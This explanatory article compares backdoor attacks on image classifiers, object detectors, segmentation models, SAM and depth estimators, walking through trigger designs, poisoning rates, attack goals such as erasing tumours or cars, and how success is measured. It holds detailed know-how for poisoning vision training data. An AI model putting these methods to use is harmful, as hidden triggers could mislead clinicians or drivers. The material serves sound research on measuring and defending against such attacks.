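# Backdoor attacks on image segmentation and object detection compared with image classification

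## Backdoors and the three kinds of output

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor. Most research on backdoors in computer vision concerns image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Object detectors draw boxes around the things they find, and segmentation models label every pixel. These two tasks have outputs with a spatial layout and are usually called dense prediction. Attackers can plant backdoors in all three kinds of model, but classifiers are the simplest case, and the vocabulary for the other two comes from classification.

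### How a classifier learns a backdoor

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 50,000 photographs in ten classes, including birds, frogs, horses and trucks. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Before training starts, an attacker takes 500 of the photographs, none of which shows a bird, pastes a small white square into the corner of each one and changes its label to "bird", the target class. The poisoning rate, the share of training images the attacker has altered, is 1%.

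Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the loss of such a training run as the sum of one term over the clean images and another over the altered ones. The developer's ordinary training procedure lowers both at once. The model lowers its loss on the 49,500 clean photographs by learning to recognise what they show. This does not help with the other 500, because a frog, a horse and a truck now have the same label and little in common except the square. The model therefore learns to treat the square as evidence for "bird" strong enough to outweigh a plainly visible truck. Because clean photographs contain no square, learning this barely interferes with learning to recognise what they show.

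The false labels help make the attack work. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class passed a 50% success rate. The model could recognise those images by their content, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger. The attack worked once they distorted the images slightly, which made the content harder to learn from while the label still looked right to a person.

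A developer who checks the finished model on held-out photographs finds nothing wrong, since none of them contains the square.

### Who the attacker is

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) started this line of research. Its first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. In one version, the attack aimed to make the network label every triggered digit as the next digit up. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, so the backdoor caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean digits. The backdoored network gave the attacker's chosen label for 99.44% of triggered digits.

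Gu and colleagues' second experiment used a detector, Faster R-CNN, trained on US traffic signs. When a trigger about the size of a Post-it note was added to stop signs, the detector labelled more than 90% of them as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Detectors were therefore among the first targets of backdoor attacks, although this one was scored like a classifier, by the share of signs that received a given class. The results also show that an average can hide a large drop in one class. With one of the three triggers, a picture of a bomb, mean accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

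The attacker in that work is the trainer. A user sends out a network design and a dataset, gets back trained weights, and accepts them if they are accurate enough on a private validation set. The trainer can change anything, including the data, the learning rate and individual weights. Most later work assumes a weaker attacker. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model or the other training images and can only add a few images of their own. In face recognition, adding about 50 poisoned images to roughly 600,000, a poisoning rate below 0.01%, was enough for a success rate above 90%.

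In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) make what has become the usual assumption, that the attacker is a third-party data provider who alters part of the training set but takes no part in the training. The altered part has to be small because a large number of wrong labels would be easy to find.

Some studies, including in medicine, use a different threat model. In *BAPLe++* (2026), which concerns large pretrained medical models, the attacker may be a service provider who receives a user's clean data and returns a backdoored prompt, a small learned add-on that adapts the model to a task. This difference matters when comparing results. Guo and colleagues distinguish attackers with full control of training from those with partial control, and point out that the former can design a loss function to make the backdoor easier to implant. A data supplier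 has to rely on whatever training the developer runs.

### Two numbers for a classifier

Evaluating a backdoored classifier takes one score for the ordinary job and one for the attack.

Clean accuracy = clean test images given the correct label ÷ all clean test images

Attack success rate (ASR) = triggered test images given the target label ÷ all triggered test images whose true class is not the target

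Turner and colleagues write the second as the conditional probability Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t], where T adds the trigger to image x, f is the model, y is the true class and t is the target.

The condition after the bar, which excludes images that already belong to the target class, is easy to overlook. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares 20 attacks and 32 defences on datasets including CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images in ten equal classes. If the target class is "bird" and every test image carries the trigger, a perfect classifier with no backdoor still labels the 1,000 birds correctly, so an ASR computed over all the images is 10%. If a backdoor works on half of the other 9,000 images, the ASR over all the images is (4,500 + 1,000) ÷ 10,000 = 55%, while the true rate is 50%. The error grows as the number of classes shrinks. In a balanced test of "disease" against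 "no disease", a perfect model with no backdoor would score 50%.

Not all papers follow the stricter definition. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that covers all test images, excluding none, so two published rates may not measure the same thing.

Even with the exclusion, an unpoisoned model seldom has an ASR of exactly zero, because it misclassifies some images as the target class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) reports a baseline ASR of 2.9% on a two-class set of chest X-rays. Poisoning 1% of the training set, about 47 of 4,708 images, raised the ASR to 98.9%. Clean accuracy was 0.869, compared with 0.866 without poisoning, a gap much smaller than the spread between training runs. At 10% poisoning, mean clean accuracy fell to 0.756 and varied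 widely between runs, so an attacker who poisoned that much data would have risked discovery to gain about one percentage point of ASR. The X-rays measured only 28 by 28 pixels, and the 3-by-3 trigger covered more than 1% of each image, which is large by the standards of a full-size scan.

### One CT slice, three outputs

For example, a single 512 by 512 pixel slice from an abdominal CT scan might show a liver with a tumour, two kidneys and the spleen.

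A classifier returns one label for the slice, such as "tumour". A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. In this slice, it puts one box around each organ and a smaller one, marked "tumour, 0.91", inside the liver. A segmentation model returns a mask, which gives a class to each of the slice's 262,144 pixels, most of them "background".

A backdoor in the classifier has to change one label. A backdoor in the detector might remove the tumour's box or change its class, and one in the segmentation model might relabel the tumour's pixels as liver. With the detector and the segmentation model, the rest of the output usually has to stay the same, because a radiologist who sees a kidney vanish along with the tumour will distrust the whole result.

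Plain accuracy is nearly useless for judging a mask. If the tumour covers 1,000 pixels, a model that misses it completely but gets everything else right still labels 99.6% of the slice correctly. Evaluators therefore measure the overlap between the region the model predicted and the reference region an expert drew.

### Scoring regions and boxes

**Intersection over union (IoU)** is the number of pixels two regions share divided by the number in at least one of them. If the reference tumour has 1,000 pixels and the predicted tumour has 800, with 600 in common, the union is 1,000 + 800 − 600 = 1,200 pixels and the IoU is 600 ÷ 1,200 = 0.50.

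**Mean IoU (mIoU)** is the average of the IoU over the classes. With 0.99 for background, 0.90 for liver and 0.50 for tumour, it is 2.39 ÷ 3 = 0.80. Unlike in plain accuracy, each class counts equally, however few pixels it has. But the mean can hide a failure on one class. If the tumour's IoU drops to zero and the other two stay the same, the mIoU is still 0.63, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the model has missed the tumour, the class a surgeon cares about most.

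**The Dice score**, the usual measure in medical segmentation, is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two sizes. For the same tumour it is 2 × 600 ÷ (1,000 + 800) = 0.67. For a single region, Dice can be calculated from IoU as 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). Dice is higher than IoU whenever the overlap is partial, so a Dice of 0.67 in one paper is equivalent to an IoU of 0.50 in another.

Both scores penalise small errors heavily when the structure is small. Shifting a square of 100 by 100 pixels sideways by one pixel gives a Dice of 0.99 with the original, but the same shift gives 0.80 for a square of 5 by 5. When a slice has no tumour and the model predicts none, Dice is zero divided by zero, so the evaluator has to adopt a convention. Partly for these reasons, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing validation metrics for biomedical images, bases the choice on the particular problem.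 For example, it treats liver segmentation in CT as large-object segmentation, and a small tumour inside that liver is a different case.

Evaluators of object detectors first use IoU to decide whether a predicted box counts as a hit. Suppose a predicted box of 40 by 40 pixels sits 10 pixels to the right of a reference box of the same size. The boxes share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Under the common threshold of 0.5, this is a hit as long as the class is right and no more confident box has already matched the same object. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector has found. Both depend on how confident a box must be to count, so evaluators rank the boxes by confidence and recompute precision and recall as they add each one.

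**Average precision (AP)** for one class is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. Suppose the test images contain two tumours and the detector returns three tumour boxes: a hit with confidence 0.9, a false alarm with 0.8 and another hit with 0.6. After the first box, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After the third, precision is 0.67 and recall is 1. The AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83.

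**Mean average precision (mAP)** is the mean of the AP over the classes. If the same detector has an AP of 1.00 for kidneys, its mAP over the two classes is 0.92. Benchmarks use different IoU thresholds, and some average over several, so an mAP means little unless the thresholds are given.

On clean images, segmentation models are evaluated with mIoU or Dice and detectors with mAP, just as classifiers are evaluated with accuracy. There is no equally standard measure of attack success rate for segmentation and detection. Lan and colleagues count pixels, *AnywhereDoor* (2025), an attack on detectors, counts boxes, and Abbasi and colleagues describe the rate as the fraction of triggered inputs on which the error the attacker wants occurs.

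Abbasi and colleagues also claim that dense tasks generally add difficulties for both attackers and defenders, because the model has to handle spatial context, features at several scales, and consistency among pixels or candidate boxes. This is plausible, but it combines the difficulty of planting a backdoor when the output is spatial with the difficulty of measuring it. These need separate evidence, because an attack could be easy to carry out and hard to score, or the reverse.

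## What the attacker wants the mask to show

How hard a backdoor is to plant or score depends partly on the output the attacker wants. With a classifier, the attacker wants one fixed label, even when an image can show several diseases at once. In *Explainability Matters* (2021), a paper on such medical images, the attacker marks one chosen disease as present and all others as absent, whatever the patient has.

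An attacker can give every triggered image the same label in classification, but segmentation requires a different false mask for each image, made from the true one. Livers differ in size and position, so a single fixed mask would fit hardly any patient, and an outline that doesn't match the scan looks wrong at a glance.

### A rule in place of a label

The usual rule changes one class and leaves the others alone. Let y(p) be the true class of pixel p, v the victim class, whose pixels the attacker wants mislabelled, and t the target class they should receive. The mask the attacker wants, ŷ, is then

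ŷ(p) = t if y(p) = v, and ŷ(p) = y(p) otherwise.

In the CT slice with the liver tumour, v might be "tumour" and t "liver". The rule then relabels the tumour's 1,000 pixels as liver and leaves the other 261,144 unchanged. It changes nothing in a slice without a tumour, so even a perfect backdoor would have no visible effect there.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, write such rules as an "attack matrix", with a row for each true class and a column for each class the attacker can assign. Every row contains a single 1. For a model with three classes, the tumour attack looks like this:

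| True class | Background | Liver | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Liver | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tumour | 0 | 1 | 0 |

There is no attack if all the 1s are on the matrix's diagonal, and moving the 1 in one row relabels one class. A segmentation model with ten classes allows 90 such moves, compared with only ten fixed targets for a ten-class classifier.

Attacks on classifiers can also make the false label depend on the true one, as Gu and colleagues did in a digit experiment that raised each label by one. Li and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the contrast with segmentation when they write that all existing classification attacks gave every poisoned image the same label. The larger difference is how much of the output must stay correct. Besides an unobtrusive trigger and normal behaviour on clean images, Li and colleagues require the model to keep labelling the other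 classes correctly in triggered images, which has no equivalent in classification because a classifier gives each image only one label.

Not every later paper states that pixels outside the victim class should keep their correct labels when the trigger is present. *ConSeg* (2025), for instance, describes an effective attack as one that makes the model segment the victim class as the target class while staying accurate on benign inputs. Taken literally, this description would also cover a model that labels every pixel of a triggered street scene as road.

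### From a borrowed mask to people labelled as palms

In 2021, Li and colleagues moved from changing the label of the whole image, as attacks on classifiers do, to changing the labels of only selected parts. They trained three segmentation networks (DeepLabv3, DenseASPP and DANet) on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes in which every pixel is labelled with a class. The trigger was either a black line eight pixels wide or an ordinary object already in the picture. With an object as the trigger, the attacker doesn't need to alter the image.

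The researchers first replaced the whole mask of every poisoned image with the mask of one randomly chosen road scene. In the "N-to-1" attack, they poisoned 10% of the images, relabelling the pixels of all classes as "wall". In the "1-to-1" attack, they poisoned nearly 20% of the images, relabelling only people, as "palm". The success rates below are shares of pixels, and each range covers the three networks.

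| Goal | ASR, black line | ASR, object as trigger | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask of one road scene | 97–99% | 63–70% (grass) | 9–14% |
| Every class to wall | 99–100% | 51–72% (wall) | 15–17% |
| Person to palm | 78–83% | 72–76% (wall) | 0% |

The N-to-1 attack fits the matrix, with every 1 in the "wall" column, but it produces the same blank mask for every picture. This is the classifier's goal applied to every pixel. Only the attack on people requires the model to find something in the image and relabel just those pixels. With the black line as the trigger, it was the least successful of the three, even though Li and colleagues poisoned about twice as many images for it as for the N-to-1 attack. With an object as the trigger, however, it did best on all three networks. Since the goals also differ in their classes and poisoning rates, these results don't settle whether a selective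 goal is harder to train into a model.

In Li and colleagues' person-to-palm attack with the black line, 74–77% of all pixels in the output for triggered images matched the mask the attacker wanted. On clean images, the same networks matched the true mask for 74–76% of pixels. By this coarse measure, the networks produced the attacker's mask about as accurately as the true one. In all the black-line attacks, mIoU on clean images stayed within one percentage point of the unpoisoned models' score.

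### Objects and background

*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacker's goals by what they would mean to someone using the mask, which a matrix of every possible class swap does not show. It separates objects, which can be counted and have clear boundaries (cars, people), from "stuff", which fills a region without a definite shape (road, sky, vegetation) and which the paper calls background. The victim and the target can each come from either group, which gives four kinds of attack. Two more kinds limit when or where an attack takes effect. An instance-level attack changes only a chosen object, and a conditional attack needs some other circumstance besides the trigger.

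The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for one network, ConvNeXt-T, on BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. They did not test medical images, so the medical column is only an illustration.

| Goal | Tested on | ASR (pixels) | Medical illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to object | Car to person | 93.5% | A tumour becomes a harmless cyst |
| Object to background | Car to road | 94.3% | A tumour becomes the tissue around it |
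| Background to object | Road to car | 98.4% | Healthy tissue becomes a tumour |
| Background to background | Pavement to road | 93.2% | None in most organ and lesion datasets |
| Single instance | One car to road | 90.8% | One of several metastases disappears |
| Conditional | Red car to road | 90–92% | A tumour disappears only in scans with contrast agent |

Background-to-background attacks, which relabel one background class as another, usually have no medical counterpart because datasets of organs and lesions tend to put everything outside the named structures into one class. The closest case is a brain scan divided into grey and white matter. Attacks on a single instance make sense for lesions, because a patient may have a dozen, but not for the spleen.

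The distinction between object and background is also less clear in medical images. The liver is an object when the task is to separate organs, but it is background when the task is to find a tumour inside it. Relabelling the tumour as liver can therefore be described either as swapping one structure for another or as removing the tumour. The second description is more useful for judging harm, because the surgeon sees no tumour in the mask.

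For the 98.4% success rate at inventing cars, Zhang and colleagues count only the pixels in the region where the false car should appear, not the rest of the road. The attacker therefore has to choose a place and a shape as well as two classes. An attack matrix can't represent the place or shape because it treats all road pixels alike. The success rates also depend on the choice of classes and the position of the trigger, so the order of the rows doesn't reliably show which goals are harder.

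Zhang and colleagues write that earlier attacks on segmentation only turned objects into background. The N-to-1 attack of 2021 doesn't fit that description, since it relabelled everything, including floors and skies, as palm, and it is debatable whether palm counts as background. By 2025, another group had also turned individual cars into people.

### One car among several

In *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that receives a colour picture and a thermal picture of the same street. They objected that existing attacks changed all the objects of the victim class at once, when an attacker may care about only one.

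To make a poisoned example, the attacker picks a car at random from those with more than twice the trigger's area. The attacker places a patch at the car's centre in the colour picture and a black-and-white checkerboard at the same spot in the thermal one, then changes only that car's label. The other cars keep their true label, so a model that responded to the trigger by relabelling every car would have a higher training loss. The earlier rule's condition "pixel p belongs to the victim class" becomes "pixel p belongs to the object that carries the trigger".

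On FMB, a dataset with 15 classes and 1,220 training pairs, the attack changed 68.5% of the triggered car's pixels to the target class at a poisoning rate of 1% and 86.6% at 5%. Raising the rate to 15% added only about two and a half points. An unpoisoned model gave the target class to 9.0% of those pixels. On MFNet, a smaller dataset, the attack changed only 39.1% of the pixels at 1% poisoning, but about 85% at 5%. The choice of target class mattered less than the poisoning rate. At 5% poisoning on FMB, Jiao and colleagues changed 86.9% of the car's pixels when the target was person, 88.4% when it was road, 81.0% for vegetation and 80.3% for sky. The backdoor also lowered mIoU on clean FMB images from 49.8% to 45.1%.

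The evidence that the attack spares the other cars is weaker. The success rate covers only the car with the trigger. The other cars count only towards the mIoU of the remaining image, where errors on them can go unnoticed. The only other evidence Jiao and colleagues give is example pictures. In one, they put triggers on two cars and both changed class.

According to *RePAIR* (2026), earlier work by Mao and colleagues (2023) placed triggers on objects of varying classes during training while keeping the target class fixed. After training, the attacker could then choose which class to attack by where they put the trigger.

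Zhang and colleagues report similar rates for single instances. When they targeted one car, 89.3% of its pixels became "person" in one attack and 90.8% became "road" in another, compared with 93.5% and 94.3% when they targeted every car. For the conditional attack, they trained the model to change the class of a triggered car only if it was red. When 1% of the training samples were poisoned this way, the rate was 95.2% for "person" and 89.7% for "road". At 25%, the rates were 99.2% and 92.0%. None of these rates measures how often a triggered blue car also changes class, so readers can't use them to tell a working conditional attack from an ordinary attack tested on red cars.

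### A mask that is only wrong

In all the goals so far, the attacker chooses the class the mask should show. In *Backdoor Attack on 3D Grey Image Segmentation*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) set a looser goal of making the segmentation worse. They trained a network called UNETR on 41 CT scans of the spleen and tested it on another 20. They added a faint trigger to the poisoned training scans and rotated the reference masks by 180 degrees, so that the masks showed a spleen where there was none.

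In the tests, one attacker trained the model and poisoned 20% of the scans, about eight. The other further trained a published model on about two poisoned scans of their own, equal in number to 5% of the training set. An unpoisoned model had a mean Dice score of 0.958 on clean scans, and the two backdoored models had 0.950 and 0.947. On triggered scans, the backdoored models' scores fell to 0.517 and 0.653.

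A rotated mask is still a definite target that the attacker derives from the true mask. It lies outside the attack matrix because a point's new label depends on the original label at a different point. If the model had learned this target exactly, the Dice score should be far below 0.5. The spleen lies in the upper left of the body, towards the back, so a half-turn about the centre of a full scan should leave little overlap with the original, though there could be more if the scan has been cropped around the organ. The observed scores suggest that the model did not always produce the rotated mask.

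A Dice score can't show what kind of error the backdoor caused. A mask that lies entirely inside the spleen but covers only 35% of it scores 0.52, and so does a mask of the right size that is shifted sideways and covers 52% of the spleen. A surgeon would react differently to these two errors. Xu and colleagues don't compare the predictions with the rotated masks, which would have shown whether the model had learned to produce them. They also give no score for the unpoisoned model on triggered scans, so some of the drop may come from the trigger's change to the image rather than from the backdoor. Their experiment supports the claim that a trigger can accompany a much worse mask, but not the claim that an attacker could choose the error.

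An attack that only aims to degrade the mask has no target class, so its success can't be measured by the share of pixels assigned to that class. The fair measure is how much worse the poisoned model's masks are than an unpoisoned model's on the same triggered images.

### Regions without a class

Some segmentation models have no classes. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns the region of the object there without naming it. A user who clicks on a liver tumour gets an outline with no label, so an attacker has no label to change from "tumour" to "liver".

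SAM does not assign classes, so Zhang and colleagues defined three other goals for the trigger. It can distort a region by changing its shape, size or position, erase the region, or create one where there is no object. They tested a small version of SAM 2 on LabPics, a set of 2,187 pictures of chemistry experiments and similar everyday scenes, and report success rates of 91.3% for distortion, 90.8% for erasure and 91.7% for creation. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere defines the success rate as the share of victim pixels that receive the target class, and it gives no alternative definition for SAM. For erasure, the rate may be the share of the object's pixels missing from the output. For distortion, it is unclear how far an outline has to move to count as a success. They also report no score for SAM on clean images.

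Erasing a region in a prompt-driven model is in one respect simpler than removing a tumour from an ordinary mask, because the target is fixed, as it is for a classifier: the mask should be empty for every image. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) uses this target for SAM 2 on video, as well as a second target that deforms the object's outline. At a poisoning rate of 5% on DAVIS, a video dataset, both had a clear effect while the model stayed reasonably accurate on clean videos.

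In the same experiments, the trigger was less effective at overriding the output when the prompt contained more information about the correct mask. Ordinary segmentation doesn't present this obstacle because it takes no prompt. A point indicates little about an object's extent, but a box encloses the object fairly tightly, and a user can even supply a complete mask of the object as the prompt.

Which goal would do most harm also depends on the user's part in the process. For example, a doctor who clicks on a tumour and gets nothing back will notice at once and draw the outline by hand, but an outline a few millimetres too small might go straight into a radiotherapy plan.

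### Depth maps

Monocular depth estimation models take a single photograph and predict each pixel's distance from the camera instead of a class. In *BadDepth*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attacked four such models, with a car following another in traffic as the application. They first gave every triggered image the same false depth map. That worked, but they point out that a fixed map doesn't change with the scene and is easy to detect. Like Li and colleagues four years earlier, they then targeted single objects. The trigger, a pale patch on the back of the vehicle ahead, is meant to make that vehicle disappear from the depth map and leave the rest unchanged.

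"Disappear" has no obvious meaning in a depth map. An attacker can remove a car from a class mask by relabeling its pixels as road. The equivalent in a depth map would be to replace the car's depth with the distance to whatever it hides, but a single photograph doesn't contain that distance. Guo, Zhou and colleagues find the vehicle's outline with a segmentation model and set the depth inside it to zero. A second model fills in depth values in the area around the vehicle.

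Because the attack has no target class, its success is measured by the error in the predicted distances. A prediction counts as accurate if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, which for a car 20 metres away means between 16 and 25 metres. At a poisoning rate of 10%, only 17% to 33% of the pixels in the attacked region were accurate, depending on the model. Over whole clean images, the same backdoored models were accurate for 95% to 98% of pixels. The poisoned images also varied in angle, colour, size and weather, to prepare the attack for real roads. Under such changes at test time, accuracy in the attacked region averaged between 17% and 37%, compared with 44% to 62% for two older kinds of patch trained without these variations.

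This measure has the same weakness as the Dice score in the spleen experiment. It counts predictions of 26 metres and 80 metres as equally wrong, although only the second would make the car ahead seem to be gone.

Guo, Zhou and colleagues also printed the trigger, stuck it on a real vehicle and photographed it. Since they had no true distances for these pictures, they compared the predicted depth with and without the trigger. The difference was between 10.2 and 13.9 for the four models, and between 6.6 and 12.6 in simulated frost, fog and snow. They give no unit. The size of the difference also doesn't show whether the vehicle appeared farther away, which would make a following car accelerate, or closer, which would make it brake.

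## Why one small trigger does not easily control many pixels

Once the attacker has chosen a false mask, the model still has to learn to produce it when the trigger appears. In the CT slice with the liver tumour, a mark in the corner of the scan would have to change the predicted label of every tumour pixel, some of them hundreds of pixels away, without changing the rest of the mask.

*ConSeg* states that backdoors are generally harder to plant in segmentation models than in classifiers because the predicted labels of many pixels have to change together, a small local pattern has less effect on models that draw on the whole image, and the false labels can contradict what the model has learned about which things appear together. Planting them is probably also harder because the pixels outside the victim class must keep their labels, and because correctly labelled pixels far outnumber falsely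 labelled ones during training. The experiments support some of these explanations much better than others.

### How a segmentation model uses context

A grey pixel could belong to a road, a car or a cloud, so a segmentation model has to look at what surrounds it. Convolutional networks do this with small filters. A 3-by-3 filter combines each point with its eight neighbours. DeepLabV3 also spreads the nine points of the filter apart, a technique known as atrous convolution. With a spacing of r, the output at position i is

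y[i] = Σₖ x[i + r·k] w[k],

where x is the input to the filter, w holds its weights and k runs over its nine positions. At a spacing of 1 the filter covers 3 by 3 points, and at a spacing of 12 it covers 25 by 25 with the same nine weights. DeepLabV3 runs several spacings side by side and joins the results, so each point receives fine detail from nearby and coarser information from farther away. PSPNet, another common network, pools information over regions of several sizes. Transformers such as SegFormer use attention, which lets each part of the image take in information from every other part.

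Without these connections, a sticker on the pavement could not affect the label of a car across the street. But they also carry evidence for the true label, such as the car's wheels and windows, and the trigger has to outweigh that evidence at each of the car's pixels. A classifier gives one label for the whole image, so the trigger has to outweigh the evidence only once.

Neighbouring pixels share nearly all their context, so a trigger strong enough to change the predicted label of one will usually change the next one too. Changing the labels of a car's 10,000 pixels is therefore not equivalent to 10,000 separate attacks. The difficulty depends less on the number of pixels than on how far the trigger's influence reaches.

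### Hello Kitty and the missing cars

Lan and colleagues designed their Influencer Backdoor Attack so that the trigger doesn't have to touch the objects it makes the model mislabel, since someone who puts a sticker by the roadside can't control where the cars will be. They used Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 2,975 training images, which they resized to 512 by 1,024 pixels. The trigger was a 55-pixel-square picture of Hello Kitty, covering about 0.57% of the image. In each poisoned image, they placed it at random inside one object or surface other than a car and relabelled every car pixel as road.

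They also tried two changes to the poisoned images. One put the trigger as close as possible to a car. The other kept the trigger's random position but gave 50,000 other pixels, nearly a tenth of the image, labels drawn at random from the classes in the same picture. The table shows the share of car pixels that DeepLabV3 labelled as road when the trigger was present.

| Poisoning rate | Random position | Next to a car | Random position and random labels |
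|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 27.65% | 54.89% | 66.89% |
| 5% | 62.13% | 82.45% | 92.46% |
| 10% | 72.31% | 87.06% | 95.14% |
| 20% | 93.04% | 95.46% | 96.75% |

An attacker using the plain version has to poison about a fifth of the dataset, nearly 600 images, to make the model misclassify more than 90% of the car pixels. With the random labels, about 150 images are enough.

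The plain attack easily preserved average performance on the other pixels. Non-victim mIoU, which measures the mask with the car pixels left out, was 71.4% for the unpoisoned model and 71.2% for the plain attack at 20% poisoning. However, an average can hide local damage. In one *ConSeg* example, a Hello Kitty trigger meant to relabel people also changed the labels of a dog standing near it. A patch also covers part of the scene while the labels beneath it stay the same, so FIBA, an attack by Feng and colleagues on medical images, avoids patches.

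The attack's success depended heavily on the size of the trigger. At 10% poisoning, Lan and colleagues got a success rate of 0.8% with triggers 15 or 25 pixels wide, 14% at 30 pixels and 73% at 55. The rate fell to 39% at 80 pixels, and at 95 pixels the attack failed completely. It fell because the researchers required the trigger to fit inside a single object or surface, and left an image unpoisoned when no area was large enough. When they dropped this rule for such images, the 95-pixel trigger reached 92%, though clean mIoU fell from 73.4% to 69.3%.

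The choice of network made as much difference as the choice of trigger. At 1% poisoning, the plain attack changed the labels of 63% of car pixels in SegFormer, a transformer, compared with 28% in DeepLabV3. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's access to the whole image. Zhang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their car-to-road test, ViT-B and DeiT-S, two transformers that compare all parts of the image at once, were slightly harder to attack (92% and 90%) than the convolutional ConvNeXt-T (94%). They suggest that a small trigger has less influence among so many comparisons.

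The two results are compatible if whole-image attention helps mainly when the trigger is far from the victim. Zhang and colleagues put the trigger at the centre of the car, where a convolutional network needs no long-range connections. They also used a 20% poisoning rate, and at that rate Lan and colleagues' networks differed by only about five points.

### Distance depends on the training

Lan and colleagues then moved the trigger away from the cars in the test images. They measured distance from the trigger's centre to the nearest car pixel. These are the results for DeepLabV3 at 5% poisoning:

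| Distance in pixels | Random position | Next to a car | Random position and random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | 62.1% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| 60–90 | 62.1% | 57.4% | 91.3% |
| 90–120 | 61.1% | 50.1% | 91.1% |
| 120–150 | 54.7% | 45.6% | 90.8% |

Only the model trained exclusively with triggers next to cars shows the steep fall, so distance is not a fixed barrier. At 1% poisoning, its fall was even larger, from 55% to 9%. That model had learned to label a car as road when a trigger was close to it, and a distant trigger didn't fit that pattern. The model trained with triggers in random positions lost only about seven points, and the one trained with random labels lost less than two.

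Combining the two improvements gave 94% within 60 pixels but only 46% beyond 120. Lan and colleagues suspect that when a nearby trigger is available, the model learns the short-range link and training does little to teach it a longer one.

The researchers attribute the effect of the random labels to context. In their account, the model can't predict the label "pavement" from the appearance of a tree pixel, so it has to take in more of the picture to reduce its loss, which makes it more responsive to a distant trigger. Consistent with this account, labels from classes in the same image raised the success rate, whereas giving all the selected pixels one fixed class, or no class, lowered it. But the researchers did not measure whether the network used more information from distant parts of the image, and *ConSeg* objects that the rationale remains unexplained.

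The evidence on distance also stops at 150 pixels, in an image 1,024 pixels wide, so a trigger at the opposite edge is untested. The evidence comes, in effect, from one network, because in Lan and colleagues' appendix the PSPNet and SegFormer figures at 1% poisoning are the DeepLabV3 figures multiplied by a constant. For the trigger placed next to a car, for example, SegFormer's rate is 1.55 times DeepLabV3's in all four distance bands. Separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so the PSPNet and SegFormer figures add little independent support.

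### A printed trigger

To test the attack outdoors, Lan and colleagues printed Hello Kitty on a sheet 841 millimetres square, placed it on roads, trees and posts, and filmed each scene with and without it. From the videos they took 265 frames. They had no hand-drawn masks, so they used an unpoisoned model's output as the reference. The backdoored models, trained at 10% poisoning, labelled these shares of the car pixels as road:

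| Version of the attack | Digital trigger | Printed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 72.3% | 60.2% |
| Next to a car | 87.1% | 63.5% |
| Random position and random labels | 95.1% | 64.3% |

The backdoor still worked when the lighting and camera angle changed, which also changed the trigger's apparent size, but the two improved versions lost most of their advantage. Random labels added 23 points to the plain attack on the test set but only four outdoors. A likely explanation is that the network didn't reliably recognise the printed trigger, so helping information from it reach the car made little difference. The experiment can't confirm this because the streets, the camera and the reference labels also changed.

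### On the victim or beside it

Zhang and colleagues put the trigger on the object itself. Theirs is also smaller, a semi-transparent shape one eighth as wide as its victim, so a car 200 pixels wide gets a trigger 25 pixels wide. Moving it had very different effects on two attacks against cars:

| Trigger position | Car to person | Car to road |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the car | 93.5% | 94.3% |
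| Random point on the car | 92.8% | 88.9% |
| Random point outside the car | 90.2% | 70.1% |

Zhang and colleagues report that position matters much more when the attack is meant to relabel the car as road, but they don't explain why, and the reason is not obvious. A patch on the car may hide some of the evidence that it is a car, but that should help both attacks about equally, so it would not explain the difference.

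The result also disagrees with an experiment by Lan and colleagues, who attacked the same pair of classes and found almost no benefit from putting the trigger on the car. At 1% poisoning, the success rate was 27.6% with the trigger on the car and 27.7% with it off the car. At 20%, the rates were 92.7% and 93.0%. Their trigger was opaque and had a fixed size. A large, conspicuous trigger may work anywhere near the car while a faint one may have to be on it, but nobody has tested this by varying size and position together.

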